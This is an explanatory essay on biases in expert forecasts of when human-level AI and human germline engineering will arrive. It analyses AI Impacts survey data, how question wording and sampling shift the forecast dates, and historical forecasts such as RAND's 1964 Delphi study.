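# Biases in Expert Forecasts of When Transformative Technologies Will Arrive

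## What is an expert timeline, and where can bias enter it?

An expert timeline is a specialist's forecast of when a technology will exist. It can be a single date, a range of dates, or a list of probabilities for successive years. Research funders, students choosing a field, and governments planning rules rely on these forecasts, usually long before anyone can check them.

An expert timeline can come from a survey or from a single expert. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked in December 2024 in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50%. HLMI is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. Progress Educational Trust's *towards the creation of sperm and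 eggs in the lab*, citing the Guardian, reports an estimate by Katsuhiko Hayashi, a developmental geneticist at the University of Osaka, that his team is about seven years away from viable laboratory-grown human sperm.

Trusting the 2042 forecast means assuming that respondents understood HLMI in roughly the same way and that the one in ten who answered resemble those who didn't. It also means assuming that publishing papers on machine learning gives a person some insight into when machines will overtake human workers, which isn't obvious. Hayashi knows the remaining laboratory steps better than almost anyone, but he is forecasting his own project. His seven years could be a middle estimate or the time needed if nothing goes wrong. "Viable" might mean sperm that can fertilise an egg, or sperm that leads to a healthy child, which would take longer to show.

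### The two technologies

Human-level AI has no agreed definition. HLMI is a demanding version, since it covers every task. Other definitions require only the ability to do most economically valuable work, or the versatility of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, separates three stages: a capable system exists somewhere, people put it to wide use, and it begins to change productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

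Human germline engineering means changing or selecting the DNA that a future child inherits and can pass on. The term covers at least three different projects, so a forecast date for one does not apply to the others.

Editing an embryo means altering its DNA at chosen places shortly after fertilisation, for example to correct a single mutation that causes a disease.

In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells. Scientists reprogram an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, into a stem cell, then steer it through the stages by which the body makes eggs or sperm. The whole process works in mice and has produced live young. It did not yet work in humans when the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023) reviewed the field. *实验室培养精子* (文, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, describes a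 July 2026 result in which human cells grew into sperm precursors inside mice and then stopped developing. IVG matters here because it could supply very large numbers of embryos to choose from, and because it might make genetic changes to eggs and sperm easier, though it does not by itself change anyone's DNA.

The third project is large polygenic change. Height and the risk of many common diseases depend on many DNA variants, each with a small effect, so changing such a trait substantially would require changing or selecting many variants at once. Success in correcting one mutation would be little evidence of when that will become possible.

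### Reading a set of probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a cumulative distribution rather than a single date. This is a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Suppose an expert on some technology answers as follows.

| By the end of | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

Her median date is 2040, when the curve crosses 50%. Her 10–90% range runs from 2030 to 2070 and holds 80% of her probability. The last 10% covers every later year and the possibility that the technology never arrives.

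The expert's median of 2040 means that she gives equal odds to arrival before 2040 and to arrival later or never. A newspaper that printed "expert says 2040" would suggest that she predicts arrival in that year, but she gives only a 20% chance to the five years from 2035 to 2040. The newspaper would also omit that her range is lopsided, with ten years before the median and thirty after it.

Researchers can ask for points on such a curve in two ways. A fixed-probability question gives the probability and asks for the year ("when does the chance reach 50%?"). A fixed-year question gives the year and asks for the probability ("what is the chance by 2040?"). A perfectly consistent expert's answers to both kinds of question would fit the same curve, but real experts are less consistent.

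*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one person's timeline for when AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of the probability spans 18 years. The blogger leaves a quarter of the probability after 2045 partly because he suspects he may be wrong about everything.

### Five steps from a belief to a published date

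Bias can enter at the first step, when an expert forms a private belief about the date. People who have spent their careers on a technology may especially hope that it succeeds, and may therefore expect it sooner, without any intent to mislead. Two more specific versions of this wishful thinking tie the date to the expert's own remaining life or career.

Next the expert decides what to say, and incentives can bias that choice. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, points out that few people bother to write books about exciting things that won't happen for a while. The notes compare public statements with survey answers from similar groups and find that the public dates are 0 to 23 years earlier. This gap is consistent with a reporting bias, though the notes describe the comparison as very cursory. Concern for reputation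 could also lead experts to state later dates than they believe. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson observed that researchers who remember the field's failed predictions try hard to stay respectable.

The wording of a question can also produce a framing effect. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, the median moved from 2042 to 2098. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews used a looser definition, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the 103 researchers it asked, 22.3% answered that such a system already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. The poll is small and proves little about AI, but it shows how much room a definition leaves for interpretation. Forecasts about laboratory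 sperm also depend on which milestone is meant. Jiji Press' *Japan Team Creates Mouse Testicular Organoids in Vitro*, on work by Hayashi's own team, puts a birth from sperm made in human laboratory tissue more than ten years away. That need not contradict the estimate of "about seven years" for viable sperm, because a birth would come later.

Wording does not always matter this much. The 2023 survey asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in four differently phrased questions, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts also keeps its questions almost identical from one round to the next, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A change in wording is therefore unlikely to explain a shift in the median date between rounds.

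The fourth step is the sample, where selection effects can come from who enters a field, who receives the question and who answers it. For the 2024 survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team suspects that the sample has too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. If company staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, having too few of them makes the median later. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, that would make it earlier. The net effect can't be inferred from the response rate. Hayashi's forecast has a sample of one, and the press noticed him because his laboratory is among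 the most successful.

Last, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts reply 2035, 2045, 2060, "never" and "never". The median of all five is 2060. An analyst who drops the "never" answers because they aren't dates gets 2045, and dropping them always makes the result too early. The choice between a median and an average matters too. On the general question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, Portfolio gives an average of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the same replies. Neither is wrong, but readers will get a different picture of the field depending on which one they see.

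### Bias, noise and honest uncertainty

Bias here means error in a predictable direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that reads a kilo high one morning and a kilo low the next is noisy. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but not the bias, so a survey of thousands of experts can still be years off if they all err in the same direction.

With dates the arithmetic is simple. Take each forecast's error as the forecast year minus the year of arrival. The average error measures the bias, and the spread of the errors around that average measures the noise. The two add up:

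average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If three experts predict that a technology will arrive in 2035, 2040 and 2045 respectively, and it arrives in 2050, their errors are −15, −10 and −5 years, an average of −10. The average squared error is about 117. Of that, 100 comes from their shared bias toward early dates and only about 17 from disagreement among them.

Errors about one technology are not enough to show that the three forecasters are biased, though. An unforeseeable event, such as a war or a funding collapse, may have delayed the technology by a decade and made all three forecasts wrong. Evidence of bias comes from errors in the same direction across many technologies that were not all delayed by the same event.

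Honest uncertainty differs from both because it isn't an error. The expert in the table above, who gave 2030 to 2070, has made no mistake if the technology arrives in 2065. But if she gives many such ranges and far fewer than eight in ten contain the true date, she has made one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. In the surveys that Bostrom's book used, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022. That year passed without it, but a forecaster who says 10% expects this result nine times out of ten, so it is almost no evidence against the respondents.

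### Why an early date is weak evidence of bias

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic employees have an interest in the success of AI, and Anthropic published the survey. That interest could explain the gap, but so could at least two other things.

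A field's forecasts can be early because people who already expected fast progress chose to work in it. Suppose a hundred equally well-informed graduates make guesses about a technology that differ by chance. If only the half with the earlier guesses join the field, its average forecast will be early even though no one in it has skewed a forecast to serve an interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports a similar pattern, in which researchers working specifically on human-level AI gave dates that looked like the most optimistic half of those from AI researchers in general.

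The other possibility is that insiders know more. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* raises this about its own comparison, suggesting that human-level AI may really be promising and that the people closest to the work may be the first to notice. Anthropic's staff also report a different experience of AI from the public's. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff say that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of American adults. This experience may give the staff knowledge the public lacks, or it may reflect the kind of work they do, in which case it would tell them less about other people's work.

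Money at stake is equally ambiguous evidence. Sarma and colleagues treat technology companies' huge spending on AI as an informed bet, since a firm that builds data centres too early loses money. But they warn that the firms spending the most are often those making the boldest claims about dates, so the spending is not independent support for those claims. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival, whatever it believes about the date.

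Evidence could distinguish these explanations. Selection would mean that students who later join the field already give earlier dates than classmates who don't. If people's dates change only after they join, the job has changed their beliefs, through either what they learn there or what they stand to gain. Comparing people who have the same access to unpublished results but different stakes, such as outside evaluators and employees who own shares, could separate those two effects. If people distort their forecasts when they speak publicly, the same person should give different dates in public and in an anonymous survey.

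Scored forecasts would be the most useful evidence. If insiders know more, their errors on questions that resolve within a year or two should be smaller than those of outsiders. If their interests bias their forecasts, they should tend to predict events too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters that would suit this comparison. Even a good score would be limited evidence, because skill at forecasting next year's AI may not carry over to forecasting the arrival of a technology that has never existed.

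## What dates have AI researchers given, and how much does the wording change them?

Surveys on when human-level AI will arrive go back at least to 1972. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 of them. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070.

The table below covers the larger and more recent surveys. The figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the main paper on AI Impacts' survey series. The table also includes a poll from 2012 and 2013 for historical context, taken from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The last column shows the number of years between each survey and the forecast date.

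| Asked in | Source | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | a group of experts | HLMI, on an earlier definition | 2040–2050 | about 27–37 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 researchers | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 researchers | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
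| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 researchers | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | Portfolio | 1,580 researchers | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | a standing panel of experts | every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |
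| October 2026 | Playtech | 103 researchers | a wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | about 2029–2031 | 3–5 |

Four of these rows (2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024) come from the AI Impacts surveys. Their wording stayed nearly constant, so they are the best evidence on whether opinion has moved. In the 2023 round, each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year the average curve reaches 50%.

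Any such date can shift by two or three years depending on how analysts handle the data. AI Impacts first published 2059 for the 2022 round, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by a different method and got 2058 instead of 2061.

Portfolio notes that AI Impacts published the newest round in the series only in September 2026, but the round's 2042 date does not reflect anything that happened in AI during 2025 and 2026.

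### Did the distance stay constant or shrink?

The number of years respondents expected to wait fell from 45 in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. They answered 2060 in 2022 and 2042 in 2024. Under a moving horizon, where a technology always stays the same number of years away, they would have answered 2067 and 2069.

Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so the number of years remaining fell in that period mainly because six years had passed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many people signed two public letters warning about the dangers of AI, so researchers had new evidence and a new public mood to respond to. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023. That probably doesn't explain the change, because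 Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues held much the same opinions as the rest.

Before 2016 the forecast dates had moved later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some point around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. About three years later, the AI Impacts sample put the 50% date at 2061. The two surveys defined HLMI differently and reached different people, so the later date may reflect little change in opinion.

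Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the recent shortening reflects real learning from progress or a return to an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The latest forecast, 18 years, is within that range, but the earlier forecasts of 45, 41 and 38 years are not, so the habit can't explain the whole series. It could still explain future forecasts. If researchers in 2030 answer 2048, their forecasts will have stayed 18 years ahead of HLMI's expected arrival for more than five years.

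If researchers changed their dates because they had learned something, their dates for nearer and more concrete achievements may have moved too. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. Dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. A date a century away has more room to move than one eight years away, which explains part of the difference. But the HLMI and FAOL dates each moved by about a third of their original distance, while a one-year shift on a task eight years away is only an eighth.

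Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while respondents in 2016 had said 2059. Language models are directly relevant to this task. But the forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed between the two surveys.

So the distant date for HLMI doesn't move with the nearer dates for individual tasks, though it should if researchers worked it out by adding up the steps still missing. It seems more likely that many of them answer from a general impression of how fast the field is moving. The evidence is indirect, because each respondent in the AI Impacts survey saw only four of the tasks and the comparison is between averages over different people. Still, this makes the size of the 2023 jump harder to interpret as a measure of progress, even if the direction was right.

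### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent, with equal probability, to one of two forms of the timing questions. Respondents given the fixed-probability form estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-year form estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held the same beliefs on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the form of the question.

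In 2023, the first group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years (2040) and the second group's in 34 years (2057). A government asking whether HLMI was more likely than not within 25 years would have got opposite answers from the two halves of the sample.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in 2019 and found that the fixed-probability form shortened timelines by 57%. A 40-year timeline under the fixed-year form would become about 17 years under the fixed-probability form. They also fitted a statistical model that included the form of the question and facts about the respondents, such as where they had studied. In that model, only the form of the question had a statistically significant effect on the date.

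Fixed-year questions produced later dates than fixed-probability questions in the surveys of 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, so the effect is not a fluke of one sample. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. AI Impacts gives the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047. Using only fixed-probability questions would have given 2040, and using only fixed-year questions would have given 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year jump that drew so much attention to the 2023 survey.

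The mixture of forms can't have caused the jump, because AI Impacts used the same mixture in each round. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the later of the two dates in 2023 was closer than the combined date in 2022.

It isn't settled why the form of the question matters so much, but one plausible reason is that doubt is easier to express in the fixed-year form. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever come can give low percentages for every year. In the fixed-probability form, she is asked for the number of years until the chance reaches 90%, and has to write "never" instead of a number. Curve-fitting may also contribute. If a respondent puts the chance within 40 years at 30% and gives no date for 50%, that date depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

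Some respondents also misunderstood what kind of answer the question called for, although they were published machine-learning researchers who regularly work with probability. The chance that something has happened by a given year can't fall as the years go by, but 196 people in 2023, about 7% of the sample, gave lower probabilities for later years. Seven of them gave fixed-year answers that added up to 100%, which suggests that they were dividing the probability among separate periods. Others entered a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years. The analysts removed or corrected these answers.

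### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL, the automation of every occupation, is much larger. AI Impacts has asked about both in each round.

| Asked in | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These answers are in the wrong order, because FAOL should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Both definitions exclude roles where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both are based on what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

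AI Impacts asked different random subsets of the sample each question (in 2023, 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so no one person necessarily gave contradictory answers. But random subsets of one population should hold similar beliefs, so the contradiction is in the views of the group as a whole.

In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) don't claim to know why the FAOL forecast was 69 years later than the HLMI forecast, but they discuss several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. They would have to think such setbacks very likely for this to add 69 years. Respondents may also have pictured robots and physical work when they read "occupation" but not when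 they read "task". Or they may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually replace people.

The preceding questions may also affect the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. A person who has just thought about surgeons is likely to give a later date than one who has thought about tasks in the abstract. When asked which occupations would be among the last, the AI researchers often named jobs like their own. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77.

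A simple experiment could separate these explanations. The survey could ask a random half of the respondents to date the four jobs before answering about HLMI. If their HLMI date was decades later than the other half's, the order of the questions would be the cause. AI Impacts has not reported such a test.

The 2023 survey yielded a third estimate, based on researchers' views of past progress. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. If a researcher thought their area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, the rest would take another 20. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

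The agreement is weaker support for the HLMI date than it looks. HLMI covers every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest area gets there, and the median area should get there well before that. The projection also assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first. The first problem would make the projected date too early and the second would make it too late, and we can't tell how far they cancel out.

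### Forecasting what other experts will say

The AI Impacts surveys recruit new respondents for each round, so their dates can change because different people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel makes this less likely by returning to the same people, although its wording introduces a different complication.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's spring 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Superforecasters are people chosen for their strong records in scored forecasting tournaments.

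The panel's 50% date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which the agreement comes this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of human-level AI by 2050 is about 40%, though multiplying medians taken from a group gives only a rough figure. The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later. The AI Impacts date has no such condition, so comparing 2042 with 2050 understates how far apart the two groups are.

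The question also depends on what panel members will agree on, and they may not agree until years after the technology arrives. Researchers already disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think it is already here, while 3.9% think it can't be built at all. Another 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the middle answer falls around 2029 to 2031. The difference from 2042 doesn't show a sudden change of mind since 2024, because the poll had a small sample and used a looser definition.

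Questions about other people's opinions are easy to misreport, even for the people who write them. According to a comment under *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, the institute had presented one result as a 23% probability that AI progress by 2030 would match a "rapid" scenario. After criticism, it reworded the result to match the question, saying that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will say the rapid scenario fits best. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 20% even though her own probability for that scenario is close to zero.

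### How far a stated probability can move

Every date in these surveys depends on people's ability to put numbers on their beliefs, and the most dramatic evidence about that ability comes from the general public. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events with their odds gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between a 5% chance and a chance of one in 20 million.

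Grace and colleagues expect a smaller effect among AI researchers because they know the subject and are used to numbers. They add that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which makes it less likely that estimates would fall to tiny numbers. Both points are reasonable but untested, since nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers.

The four AI Impacts questions about extinction got similar answers, which is some evidence that wording matters little, but two of the answers are inconsistent with each other. One question asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could lead to the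 outcome, so its probability can't be higher. The average was also higher for the second question, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%, and the 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, had shown the same reversal. People often find an outcome more likely after reading a specific story about how it would happen, and that may have happened here.

All four questions also asked for a bare percentage, with no examples of other risks for comparison, whereas Karger and colleagues varied this format. The similar answers across the four show that researchers respond consistently to one format, but not how the same researchers would answer if they first saw a list of everyday odds.

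Question format probably shifts dates by less than a factor of a million, since most respondents put HLMI within a range of decades. The early tail of a forecast is most exposed to the problem because the probabilities there are small. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and a different format might have moved that figure considerably without anyone changing their mind about AI.

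### The researchers who answered twice

Survey results can differ between years because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match a usable earlier answer to a new one for 49. Respondents saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the same form of question as in 2016.

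In 2016, the 49 researchers as a group put a 50% chance on HLMI arriving by 2062, 46 years away. In 2019, they put the date at 2076, 57 years away. Their forecast had moved 14 years later, whereas keeping it the same distance away would have moved it only about three.

The 14-year shift in the combined opinion of these 49 specialists was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation in their answers could have produced it. It is therefore not good evidence that AI researchers grew more pessimistic. A group this small measures opinion too imprecisely to distinguish even a shift of that size from chance.

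The repeat answers also make it less clear that opinion was stable between 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues recruited a much larger fresh sample in 2019 and took its date of 2060 as a sign of stable opinion, because it was so close to the 2058 they had recalculated for 2016. But the fresh sample was asked about an easier milestone. Machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition required every task. If opinion had been stable, the easier milestone should have produced a date earlier than 2058.

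Respondents may have paid little attention to the difference between 90% of tasks and all of them, or researchers may have become more pessimistic, as the 49 seemed to, but the easier definition hid the change. The two samples differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

A defender of the surveys could answer that they ask thousands of people because individuals are bound to be erratic. Grace and colleagues make this point more cautiously. They accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that many must be far from the truth, since their answers differ so widely, but they note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

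Averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers, so a group's answer is repeatable when the wording stays the same and little happens between surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely an explosive increase in the rate of technological progress would be within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 20% each time, although the respondents changed.

But the 17 years and the 34 years are already averages, each over hundreds of people. If a question form makes nearly everyone's date earlier, that is a bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. Surveying ten times as many people would make both averages more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

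AI Impacts averages over its two forms. Averaging over the wordings as well would give a single number, but that wouldn't make it right, because the result would depend on which wordings the researchers happened to include. If someone treated HLMI and FAOL as the same event and gave the two 2023 dates equal weight, the combined date would fall around 2081, 34 years later than the published HLMI date.

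Letting experts confer doesn't obviously help either. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. The feedback can correct someone who has misread the question or missed an argument. But if everyone answers the same form of the question, the group may converge on a date that the form has already shifted.

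The other common defence is that the definitions differ, so different dates are no sign of confusion. This is plainly right for some comparisons. The Cybernews and AI Impacts respondents were dating different things, so their answers should differ. For HLMI and FAOL, it is only a partial defence. Respondents may have read "occupation" in a way that makes full automation much harder, in which case each group gave a sensible answer to the question it thought it had been asked. But someone relying on a date of 2042 reported in a newspaper still can't tell which interpretation produced it.

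The defence fails for the two question forms, because both groups had the same definition, instructions and survey year, and their dates still differed by a factor of two.

### Could an incentive effect show up against this background?

Suppose an expert's date is five years too early because bold predictions are rewarded, or because the expert hopes to live to see the technology. Whether anyone could detect that error depends on how they look for it.

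Small samples are a serious obstacle. Take an invented but not unreasonable case, in which researchers' individual dates have a standard deviation of 30 years and someone compares 50 company employees with 50 academics. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it, is

30 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 6 years

A true effect of five years is smaller than that, so the study would usually miss it. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.3 years, and a five-year effect would be easy to detect. The largest AI Impacts rounds are big enough to approach this precision, at least when both groups being compared are well represented.

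Wording also distorts comparisons between groups less when both groups take the same survey. If employees and academics answer the same random mixture of question forms, the wording shifts both groups' answers, and most, but not all, of its effect cancels out. By Zhang and colleagues' figure, the fixed-probability form shortens timelines to 43% of their length. If it shortens everyone's in proportion, a five-year gap between two groups under the other form would be about two years under this one, and a researcher could report either number as the size of the bias.

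Comparisons between different sources are much less reliable, and much of the argument about biased timelines depends on them. The notes of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, for example, report a gap of up to 23 years between public statements and survey answers. A person who writes a book or gives an interview usually names a year, which is close to what a fixed-probability question asks for. Surveys that include fixed-year questions tend to give later dates for that reason alone, and in 2023 the difference between the two forms was 17 years. Much of the gap could therefore come from the form of the answer, even if nobody shaded a forecast to win attention.

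## What did experts predict for human germline engineering, and what happened?

Nobody appears to have surveyed germline researchers repeatedly and in large numbers, as AI Impacts has done with AI researchers. The forecasts come from a panel in 1964, a public symposium in 1998, a consensus statement in 2008, interviews with one leading scientist, and a few dozen people on a forecasting website. This is too little data to measure a bias, but some of the forecasts are old enough to check. Whether they came true often depends on what counts as arrival.

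### A gene forecast and a machine forecast from 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began asking experts what the next fifty years would bring. The study, published as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), used the Delphi method, with four rounds of questionnaires for each panel. RAND approached about 150 people for its six panels. Of these, 82 replied at least once, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Panels returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

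The science panel gave dates for gene modification three times, and the wording became more exact each time.

| Questionnaire | What the panel had to date | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| Third | chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Fourth | control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes, whether or not people accept it | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

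The span of the middle half of the answers shrank from 51 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording had caused this, though they acknowledged that showing people the group's opinion puts mild social pressure on them. The panel's final agreement was unusually close. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as the event was away, or 36 years for an event in 2000.

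Whether the panel was right depends on whether it meant somatic gene therapy or embryo editing. Somatic gene therapy alters cells in a patient's body without changing what the patient's children inherit. Doctors first tried it in 1990, and the first clear successes came around 2000, so the panel's date was excellent for somatic therapy. The date was too early for embryo editing, because the first known births from edited embryos came in 2018.

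A minority of the panel expected a later date or none at all, because the genetic change would have to be made during embryonic development, when nobody could reach the foetus. They thought scientists would first need a way to grow it outside the body. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978, gave access to the embryo for only a few days, but this was long enough to make the change.

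The automation panel did much worse with machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, then asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After the researchers explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

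No machine could take such a test in 2000, but language models could by the early 2020s, some thirty years after the median date. It's hard to say when a model first deserved a score above 150, because its training data may have included published tests. The early 2020s fall inside the panel's earlier, wider range but outside its final one, so the clearer question produced more agreement but a worse forecast. This item may not be typical of the study, since RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) finds that many of the study's predictions came true, including artificial organs.

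The study also lacked at least one obvious participant. RAND (1963) invited Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had won a Nobel Prize five years earlier, but he declined because the questions did not interest him much. We can't know whether his date for gene modification would have been earlier or later.

### The 1998 symposium and the births of 2018

In March 1998, nearly 1,000 people attended a one-day symposium called "Engineering the Human Germline" at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fox (1998) reported in *Germline Gene Therapy Contemplated* that the scientists there agreed researchers would probably not be ready for the first clinical trials for at least one to two decades, or until sometime between 2008 and 2018 at the earliest.

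This kind of forecast gives only an earliest date, so it can't turn out too optimistic. The scientists would still have been right if the first trial took place in 2090. Only a trial in the first few years could have proved them wrong, and there was none.

Gregory Stock, one of the symposium's organisers, used more urgent language, describing the technology as "so nearly upon us" in Telepolis' *The Prospects for Human Germline Engineering*. According to *Engineering the Human Germline*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of the technology, Stock wanted the symposium to make heritable genetic engineering acceptable to the public.

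Center for Genetics and Society's *Engineering the Human Germline Participants* collects statements by individual speakers. The biologist Leroy Hood projected that in fifty years "we will be doing everything through the germline" instead of treating tissues in the body. His forecast runs to 2048, so it is too soon to score. W. French Anderson, a pioneer of somatic gene therapy, promised to be the first to do germline gene therapy if nobody else did it.

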